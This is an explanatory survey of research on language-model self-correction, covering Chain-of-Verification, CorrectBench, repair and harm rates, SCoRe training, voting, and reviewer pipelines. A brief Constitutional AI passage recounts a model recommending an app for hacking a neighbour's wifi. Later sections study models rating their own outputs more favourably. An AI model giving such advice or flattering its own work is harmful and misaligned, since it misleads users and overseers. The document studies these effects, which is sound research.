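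A second attempt can also take an easier route. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model must find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7. On its first attempt, the model multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, which gave 24 and the right answer, 3.

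A check can also use narrower questions than the original. After a model lists politicians born in Boston, for example, asking where each one was born requires it to recall one fact at a time instead of many people at once.

In all three cases, the model can improve its answer without detecting that the first one was wrong. Detecting an error is harder. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) points out that the probabilities used to select an answer cannot also mark it as wrong, because the selected answer has the highest probability by definition. It reports that a separate internal signal predicts which errors a model can correct, whereas the model's outward behaviour did not predict this.

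### Gains that depended on the answer key

Huang and colleagues used three prompts, which asked the model to answer, review its answer for problems, and answer again given the review. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had stopped it as soon as an answer matched the answer key, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows the results with and without the key.

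| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised twice, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense multiple choice | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense multiple choice | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, linked facts (HotpotQA) | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

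The models could often find the right answer on a later attempt, but they could not tell when they needed another attempt. On multiple-choice questions, the answer key also helps because each answer marked wrong leaves one fewer option.

The GPT-4 results come from 200 questions per test, or 100 for HotpotQA. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works out what they imply about repairs (wrong answers made right) and harms (right answers made wrong). On GSM8K, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 after one round of revision without the answer key. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so it made between zero and nine repairs and between eight and seventeen harms. With the key it reached 195, which means exactly four repairs and no harms.

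Some of the loss came from the wording of the prompt, which asked GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer and so implied that there were some. But a neutral prompt, which said the answer could be right or wrong, still cut Llama 2's score on GSM8K from 62% to 43.5% in one round. A request to verify the answer and explain lowered it less, to 58%. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which allows the critic to report an error only if it can name a specific mistake.

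Huang and colleagues found another source of inflated gains in a task where the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. In the earlier study, revision raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them, while the feedback did. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt reached 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

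In Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ryo Kamoi similarly describes detecting the error as the bottleneck. Kamoi's survey of this research, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concludes that self-correction can work with reliable outside feedback or with large-scale training specifically for it.

### Chain-of-Verification: hiding the draft from the checker

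Chain-of-Verification makes the check narrower. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps, all carried out by the same model:

1. **Draft.** The model answers the question. Asked for politicians born in New York City, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. **Plan.** It reads the question and the draft, and writes questions that test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
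3. **Check.** It answers these questions: Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. **Revise.** It compares the answers with the draft and writes a new list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

The versions of the method differ mainly in what the model can see at step 3. In the joint version, it writes the checking questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt, so a false claim in the draft can carry over into the check. The two-step version answers all the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version also leaves out the draft, but gives each question its own prompt so that the answers cannot influence one another. The factor and revise version adds a separate call that compares each answer with the draft.

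The researchers tested Llama 65B, an early open model. The list scores are the percentage of listed names that were right, and the biography scores are the percentage of stated facts that an automatic checker found support for.

| Version | Lists of people by birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
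| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not reported |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | not reported | not reported | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. On the lists, the two-step version gave most of the benefit, and separating the questions from one another added little or nothing. Each set had only 55 or 56 list questions, so the difference between the two-step and factored versions may be due to chance.

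The model also answered about 70% of the narrower checking questions correctly, although only about 17% of the names in the birthplace lists were right. In the factored version, precision on the category lists was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question repeats the claim it is supposed to test, so the model sees part of its draft again.

Much of the improvement came from deleting answers, including some correct ones. In the two-step version, the average number of wrong names per birthplace list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The loss of correct answers was proportionally smaller in the biographies. Multiplying the average number of facts by the score suggests that factor and revise cut unsupported facts from about seven to between three and four, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3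 to 8.8.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that a statement is more likely to be wrong when more of the statements before it were wrong, in both reasoning models and ordinary ones. This fits the case for hiding the draft, though some of the pattern may arise only because hard problems produce many errors.

### CorrectBench

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with others in a benchmark called CorrectBench. It tests intrinsic methods (which use only the model), external methods (which add tools such as web search), and models with special training, using about 100 questions from each dataset. The table gives average accuracy over several models for some of the methods that don't need special training. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, and MATH is a set of competition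 math problems.

| Method | Type | HotpotQA | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | none | 80.8% | 18.6% | 86.5% | 75.1% |
| Step-by-step prompt, no revision | none | 83.3% | 16.5% | 92.0% | 72.6% |
| Chain-of-Verification | intrinsic | 83.0% | 37.4% | 92.2% | 79.3% |
| Self-Refine (criticize and rewrite) | intrinsic | 85.5% | 40.7% | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Reflexion, without tools | intrinsic | 69.5% | 19.3% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
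| Reflexion, with tools | external | 88.0% | 26.9% | 89.9% | 81.4% |
| RARR | external | 85.5% | 36.8% | 88.9% | 82.8% |

These results are much more favourable to self-correction than those of 2023, but some of the gains have other explanations. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning from the start raised the score by 5.5 points, almost as much as Chain-of-Verification did, so most of the gain there seems to come from extra computation. Extra computation does not explain the gains on MATH, where the step-by-step prompt lowered the score.

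The largest gains, on GPQA, are also the least trustworthy. GPQA normally has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, yet first answers scored 18.6% on average. If Tie and colleagues kept the options, many first answers were probably in a form that the scoring could not read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that a second attempt can repair an answer's format and appear to have corrected its content.

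CorrectBench also may not test the strongest version of Chain-of-Verification. One of its tables lists one model call per question for the method, which suggests it used the joint version, where the model can see its draft answer while checking it.

Results varied most among the trained methods. A maths model trained with SuperCorrect scored 70.2% on MATH against a baseline of 41.7%, while a model trained with DCoT scored 15.6 points below the baseline on GSM8K. But the study compares different underlying models with a single baseline, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the training.

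DeepSeek-V3, which the study classes as a reasoning model, gained little from any added correction. Its first answers already scored 95% on GSM8K and 85% on MATH.

### Answers that waver

The simplest check is to ask the model whether it is sure. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked several models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The first and last columns below are calculated from their figures.

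| Model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Harm rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2% | 69.0% | 28.5% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 68% |

All of the models became less accurate. Llama had a high repair rate, but it also changed most of its right answers. On a yes-or-no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so a model that switched at random would repair wrong answers and harm right ones at the same rate. Llama's two rates were close, so its high repair rate isn't a sign of skill. The models at the top of the table changed fewer answers and were about three times as likely to change a wrong one as a right one.

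Over ten rounds of the same prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions, which is the opposite of defending a first answer. The prompt itself seems to make the model less likely to keep its answer. Zhang and colleagues tracked how strongly each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer, and found nearly the same pattern after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong." If the model treats "Are you sure?" as an objection, its behaviour resembles the overreaction to opposing advice that Kumaran and colleagues measured.

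The effect of reviewing an answer also depends on whether the model chooses from options or writes its own answer. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions with and without answer options, and had them review their earlier attempts for up to five rounds. Without options, accuracy rose in the first round or two, then levelled off or fell as the models began to replace right answers with wrong ones. With options, the models kept most right answers but seldom corrected a wrong first choice. Neither format was better overall. Models did better with options on questions about what a pronoun refers to, and better without them on questions that invite common misconceptions.

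Multiple-choice scores aren't stable under every prompt. GPT-3.5's score fell by almost half when Huang and colleagues told it to look for problems in its answers.

### Why a check can help a weak model and harm a strong one

CorrectBench also measured repair and harm rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of its harder datasets. Chain-of-Verification repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong. At these rates, the break-even formula, r / (r + h), gives about 84%, so checking every answer raises accuracy only if the model starts below that level. A model that starts at 60% would gain almost 12 points, and one that starts at 95% would lose about 5. For RARR, which checks against search results, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%, and the break-even point is about 91%.

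When a model is already highly accurate, checking its answers may lower its score even if it fixes every mistake. GPT-4 had 191 right answers and nine wrong ones on GSM8K, so fixing all nine but changing ten right answers to wrong ones would have lowered its score.

The example assumes that both models repair the same share of their errors, but the stronger one may repair a smaller share. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then returned to each model only the solutions it had got wrong. Li tested separately whether a model could detect that a solution was wrong, locate the faulty step and correct the answer.

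| Model | First accuracy | Errors detected | Errors corrected | Corrected, with the model's own guess at the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 of 148 (29%) | 19 of 148 (13%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 of 168 (27%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |

The two weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than DeepSeek did. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned badly. The evidence is weak because DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the interval for its correction rate, 6% to 35%, includes the other two models' rates.

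The models' success at detecting errors did not match their success at correcting them. Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many errors as it detected, probably by solving the problem again. The detection scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. Hints that guessed at the faulty step lowered the correction rate in the two weaker models, perhaps because a wrong guess directs attention to the wrong step. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected three more errors with them than without.

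Li did not test the check on right answers, so the study does not measure how often it spoils them. Based on the study's counts, GPT-3.5 would come out ahead if the check spoiled fewer than 45 of its 332 right answers, or about 13%. For DeepSeek, the limit is four of 470, or less than 1%.

A system can reduce the harm by checking only doubtful answers. *The Calibration Floor* accounts for this in the formula by multiplying the repair rate by the share of wrong answers selected for checking, and the harm rate by the share of right answers selected. Suppose a confidence test selected 60% of Claude's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the repair and harm rates stayed the same among the selected answers, the break-even point for Chain-of-Verification would rise from 84% to 94%.

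### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar and colleagues tried to change the two rates through training. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each MATH problem. Before the second attempt, they used a standard instruction to warn the model that its solution might contain an error. They first trained the model to imitate examples. The repairs and harms in this table are shares of all problems.

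| Training examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the model had learned never to change whether an answer was correct. Training on wrong answers paired with right ones did better, but mainly by keeping the model from making correct answers wrong. Another weakness of imitation is that the examples contain an earlier model's mistakes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting those mistakes and worse at correcting its own.

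Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own attempts are correct. In the first stage, training improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. This prevents the model from putting its best answer first and repeating it. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, with a bonus when the second improves on the first.

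Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points compared with the untrained model. The untrained model lost 11.2 points on its second attempt, so the trained model gained about 4.4 points on its own. This gain is modest, but the model made it without an answer key at test time, which the models of 2023 could not do. Researchers still use the training recipe as a baseline, as in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026).

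### Rechecking inside the reasoning

Reinforcement learning also encourages reasoning models to check their work within their traces, so the first answer a user sees may already be revised. That would help explain why a further check adds so little to models such as DeepSeek-V3.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, examined the traces of four open reasoning models on competition maths, using GPT-5 to label each step. Steps in which the model reflected on its own reasoning often made up at least a third of the trace. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others changed the approach. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result, so at most about 15% corrected an error.

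Checks can be useful even when they rarely lead to corrections. If most intermediate results are right, most checks should confirm them, but in a trace with ten rechecks, a single correction could still save the answer. The "confirming" label applies to any recheck that leaves the result unchanged, whether the result was right or the model missed an error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls the tendency to miss one's own errors a blind spot.

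Removing some of the checks gives better evidence that many are unnecessary. Long and colleagues collected past rechecks and labelled each by whether it had corrected anything. When the model began a new recheck, their system looked up similar ones and prompted the model to move on if they had rarely led to corrections. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. The models also did the most checking on the easiest of the four problem sets, so the amount of checking is a poor guide to how much a problem needs.

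### Spending the same computation on a vote

Having a model check its answer takes extra computation, which a system could instead use to generate new answers. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times, and the system returns the most common answer. The model generates each answer without the others in its context, so a mistake in one cannot influence the rest.

Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revise their own. GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% on GSM8K when it gave a single answer to each problem.

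| Responses used | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | not applicable | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Three more votes raised the score by almost three points, whereas the second round of debate didn't raise it at all. But Kumar and colleagues found that after a model was trained to correct itself, using some of the compute for corrections worked better than using all of it for independent attempts.

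Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example that amounts to 8 right and 12 wrong responses, from which a system draws nine at random. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the wrong responses all differ, but only 20.5% of the time if they all agree. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that extra samples remove random variation but amplify whichever answer the model gives most often, so a vote becomes more reliably wrong when that answer is wrong.

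Reasoning may make this problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. So agreement between a reasoning model's answers is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. In small models, voting on every question can lower accuracy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated that a perfect rule for when to vote would beat always voting in all twelve of their cases, with less than a third of the computation.

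A system can also vote first and check afterwards. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, started from a vote over 16 responses by three open reasoning models, which was right 78.4% of the time on 150 competition problems. They then collected eight more responses from the same model and replaced the voted answer only if enough of these agreed on a different one. This changed very few answers when five or six had to agree, and none when seven or eight did. When the vote was wrong, the new responses usually did not agree on any one answer.

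It worked better to have the same model write programs to solve the problem and then run them. When six of eight programs had to agree, this corrected 2.6 answers per 100 questions and made no correct answer wrong. The programs add no outside facts, but they solve the problem in a different way and leave the arithmetic to the computer. Choosing more carefully among the original 16 responses could have corrected at most 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, because in the rest none of the responses had the right answer.

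## Who should check: the author or a separate reviewer

In most of the checks described so far, the model that wrote the draft also judged it. A system can separate the two jobs by giving the check its own prompt, presenting the draft as somebody else's, or sending the draft to a different model. A critique-and-revise pipeline makes this easy because it uses separate calls to write, criticise and rewrite an answer.

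### Draft, critique, rewrite

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model for all three calls and changed only the prompt:

1. **Draft.** The model reads the task and writes an answer, y₀.
2. **Feedback.** It reads the task and the answer, and writes feedback, f₀. Examples in the prompt show feedback that points to a particular part of an answer and proposes a particular change.
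3. **Rewrite.** It reads the task, the answer and the feedback, and writes a new answer, y₁.

The last two calls repeat up to four times, or stop early if the feedback finds nothing more to fix. Every rewrite prompt contains the whole history:

yₜ₊₁ = model(task, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model's feedback is that the loop is slow and the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be better. The rewritten program uses the formula.

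The gains depended heavily on the task. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first ones by about 75% to 25%, but its score on school maths rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The weak point in maths was the second call, in which the model gave feedback on its own answers. ChatGPT found nothing wrong on 94% of the problems, although a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have missed at least three-quarters of its errors. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

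Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had already used a similar sequence at Anthropic to produce training data. They gave a helpful model requests designed to elicit harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then used a fixed instruction to have it identify how its answer was harmful or illegal, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may break the law. When they told it to remove the harmful content, it advised against hacking. They repeated these two steps with principles drawn at random from a short written list, the "constitution", and trained a model on the final versions. The answers were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first than when it revised them directly.

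The critique instruction assumes that the answer has a fault. Similar wording lowered accuracy when Huang and colleagues used it on questions that models mostly got right. It did little harm here because the researchers had chosen requests that produced bad drafts, so there were few good drafts to make worse.

### The same error in two places

Finding a fault in one's own text may be harder than finding it in somebody else's. Ken Tsui tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting identical errors in two places. In one version, the assistant's message already contains a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1, and the model continues that message. In the other, the wrong answer is in the user's message, and the model writes a new reply. The blind spot is

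1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's message) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own has a blind spot of 75%.

The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to mistakes in long solutions. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this blind spot, because the models corrected the same errors when a user appeared to have made them.

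Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without the word and 79.3% of the time with it. With thinking on, it reached 89.4%. Tsui traces the difference to training. The typical example in ordinary training sets contains no words like "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 of these examples cut its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

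The two versions differ in more than apparent authorship. A model in the middle of its own message can stop, and nobody has asked it to check anything, whereas a model given a user's message is expected to reply. The model is also expected to reply to a critique call, so using one may avoid much of the problem even when the author does the checking.

The models also had not made these errors themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message so that they appeared to be somebody else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

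### A wrong claim under another label

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written thoughts and kept only the cases in which the model carried on without correcting it. In every condition, they then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, they left the original claim in place and added an identical copy just before this instruction, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory.

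The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 cases each, and counted how often the model openly identified the claim as wrong. In ten of the combinations, at least one outside label raised that rate significantly, and the best label in each raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the ten results remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the other two combinations, the models already flagged the claim at least two-thirds of the time when told to audit.

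A second copy might help just by drawing attention to the claim, so Chen and colleagues also tried repeating the claim inside the model's thoughts. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 17% of the false arithmetic claims with the audit instruction alone, 23% with this repetition, and 70% when the copy appeared as a memory. With brackets or a neutral tag around the copy, it flagged 33% to 40%. The memory label therefore has an effect beyond repetition, but setting the claim apart from the surrounding text also matters.

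Flagging an error is not the same as answering correctly. The next table gives both rates for the two largest open models on arithmetic.

| Where the claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B, flagged | Qwen2.5-72B, final answer right | Llama-3.3-70B, flagged | Llama-3.3-70B, final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own thoughts only | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Also in a user's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
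| Also as calculator output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Also as a memory | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

With 30 cases, none of the changes in final accuracy can be distinguished from chance. The models often ignored the false claim and worked out the answer again without saying so, so the labels mainly changed whether the models mentioned the error. Mentioning it is still useful if a person or a later model call will act on it. But the researchers knew which claim was false before they copied it, while a real reviewer would have to find the false claim first.

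### A real author and an outside judge

A third kind of test starts after the error has been found and a correction written. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, asked whether models resist valid fixes to text they actually wrote. The tasks had constraints that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. For each draft that broke a constraint, the researchers found a small edit and used the program to confirm that it fixed the violation without breaking another constraint.

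The author then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation. A model from a different family judged the same draft and edit in a new conversation. Neither conversation mentioned that a program had approved the edit.

Across 85 drafts from four model families, the authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the outside judges rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7) gives no sign that the authors defended their own work. The comparison is rough because the outside judge was a different model with its own standards. Authors in every family rejected 14% to 18% of the edits, while the outside judges rejected 9% to 44%, depending on which family wrote the drafts. That variation could mask an authorship effect of several points.

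When authors did reject a good edit, they cited a flaw in it in 38 of their 39 stated reasons, for example that adding a required name spoiled a limerick's rhymes. Guey and Bougault think this suggests that the authors were looking for faults rather than protecting their drafts. This is weak evidence, because a model that was protecting its draft could give the same kind of reason.

The result is consistent with the two earlier experiments if the difficulty is in noticing an error unprompted. A model that would never have noticed a missing word may readily accept an edit that supplies it. The result may not extend to edits of style or argument, because the tasks left little room for taste and the models were mid-range.

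Telling a model who wrote an answer affects its rating of the answer more than its corrections. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models the same answers labelled as their own, another model's or anonymous. On average, across 40 model versions, the models rated answers 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the answers were labelled as their own than when they were labelled as another model's. The label did not consistently change how often the models corrected wrong answers. In one set of questions, they corrected every wrong answer under both labels, which left no room for a difference. In a harder set, final accuracy differed by 0.1 to 1.5 points between the two labels, which could be chance.

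*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) likewise reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than the same outputs attributed to other models. A tenth of a point matters little in a pipeline that acts on specific criticisms, but it could matter in one that accepts any draft above a threshold, if many drafts score close to it.

Changing the label may also capture only part of the effect of authorship. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B predicted the next word with more certainty when it read its own text than when it read other models' text, and, separately, when the text was in an assistant message. The effect of reading its own text need not involve anything like a sense of self. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models barely recognised their own code once the researchers removed surface features of style, and the one clear preference, Claude Haiku's for its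 own solutions, also disappeared. The label can have a larger effect when a decision is unfinished. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed Gemma's first answer to another model, Gemma stopped favouring that answer.

### Three reviewers for the same 100 solutions

None of these tests measured whether a critique made the final answer better or worse. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, September 2026) measured this on 100 olympiad maths problems with numerical answers.

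Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each of 100 problems once and got 52 right. A reviewer then read the problem and the solution, or only the last 2,000 characters of a long solution, and either accepted it or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, Gemini revised its solution once. The three reviewers were Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b, a mid-range OpenAI model, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. All three received the same 100 solutions, so luck in the first drafts cannot explain the differences between them.

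| | Gemini (self-review) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected, of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right drafts rejected, of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers made right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answers made wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers replaced by other wrong ones | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Rejected but left unchanged | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Tokens per problem | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

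Gemini found the most errors in its own work, but review by gpt-oss led to more repairs with fewer than half as many rejections. The 12-point gain from gpt-oss's review is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point gain from self-review could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two gains.

The models differed most in how often they rejected right answers. Gemini wrongly rejected 17 solutions that gpt-oss accepted, and the reverse never happened. In one case Gemini rejected a correct answer of 17 because of a made-up geometrical objection and changed it to 7. Llama made the opposite error, approving a wrong answer of 6 in fluent mathematical language when the right answer was 133. Its reviews doubled the number of tokens used and did not change any final answers.

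Even after a good critique, Gemini still had to correct its own draft, and it often failed. Of the wrong drafts that reviewers rejected, 78% were still wrong after revision when Gemini reviewed its own work, and 56% when gpt-oss reviewed it. Tanveer cites earlier experiments in which errors were flagged and 53% to 94% of the resulting revisions were wrong.

Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's ability determines which answers it rejects much more clearly than it determines how well they are repaired. These 100 problems strongly support the claim about rejection, but too few answers were changed to settle the claim about repair. When the writer changed an answer after a rejection, the new answer was right 9 times out of 35 with self-review and 12 times out of 24 with gpt-oss. That difference could be chance, but the gpt-oss rate is almost double the self-review rate. The groups are also not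 quite comparable, because a reviewer that flags more errors probably flags harder ones.

Ability may not explain the difference between the reviewers, either. gpt-oss and Gemini differ in training as well as skill, and the comparison includes only one model at each level of ability. Also, 16% of gpt-oss's reviews hit a usage limit and counted as acceptances. This lowers the number of errors it found, as Tanveer notes, but it may also have hidden some false rejections.

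### What a false rejection costs

Self-review rejected 35% of the right drafts but made only 6% of them wrong. The harm rate is a product:

harm rate = (share of right drafts rejected) × (share of those that the writer then changes)

When Gemini reviewed its own work, it wrongly rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. It then changed 3 of them, and since any change to a right numerical answer makes it wrong, it lost 5.8% of its right answers. Keeping the other 15 limited the harm from its bad reviews. If it had changed its answer every time, its final accuracy would have been 43%, compared with 52% without review.

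A low harm rate therefore does not show that a reviewer is good. A developer who switches to a writer model that follows criticism more readily, or changes the prompt to the same effect, could expose reviewer errors that the old writer had been ignoring. The writer's reluctance to revise also left nine wrong answers unchanged after self-review had correctly rejected them.

If a writer got 95 of 100 problems right, self-review at its measured rates would correct about one wrong answer and make five or six right answers wrong. gpt-oss made none of 52 right answers wrong, but the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 6%, so the study can't show that gpt-oss would be safe to use with a much stronger writer.

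Even a harmless false rejection uses tokens on a critique and a revision. Self-review used about 25,600 extra tokens for each additional right answer, and review by gpt-oss used about 23,700.

### When a second model pays

Reviews by gpt-oss added more than four times as many tokens as Gemini used for its first solution. That many tokens might have been enough for four more attempts and a vote, or for gpt-oss to solve the problems itself, but Tanveer tested neither. Part of a strong reviewer's apparent benefit can also come from solving the problem again, as it did with Ning and colleagues' science questions. A strong reviewer is worth using if checking an answer takes less compute than producing one, or if the draft contains useful work that the reviewer would not have done alone.

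A different reviewer may be useful even if it is no stronger, if it notices different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The reviewers listed faults, but no model revised the work.

Opus scored 28.6% when it reviewed a text in a new conversation and 27.1% when it reviewed the text in the conversation that had produced it. The score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that were right. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.0%, both with the prompt used for Opus in a new conversation. None of these differences was significant.

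Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 came within about 4 percentage points of the mixed pair, a gap that could be due to chance. So the mixed pair may have beaten the Opus pair because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model.

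The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched each complaint to Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in that comparison were in English. Opus did better on code (40.7% against 29.8%) and GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials (40.7% against 24.5%), so a developer would need to test reviewers on the kind of text they will read.

### Letting a program trigger the rewrite

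If false rejections are the main danger, a pipeline can be built so that the reviewer doesn't decide whether to rewrite an answer. Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compile, Don't Memorize* for tasks with long instructions, where an answer fails if it misses a single rule.

1. A model turns the instructions into a structured list of rules, exact terms and format requirements.
2. It writes small programs to test the rules that code can check.
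3. It drafts an answer, with the list in its prompt as a checklist.
4. The programs check the draft. If they report at least two violations, another call receives the draft and the list of violations, and makes the smallest edits that would fix them. Otherwise, the draft stands.

The prompt in the second step emphasizes avoiding false alarms, because a false alarm would lead the model to "fix" a correct draft. Requiring two violations before revising gives further protection. Suppose 20 independent checks each raise a false alarm on 2% of good drafts. At least one check would raise a false alarm on 33% of good drafts, but two or more would do so on only 6%. The drawback is that a draft with one real violation goes out uncorrected, and one violation is enough to fail these tasks.

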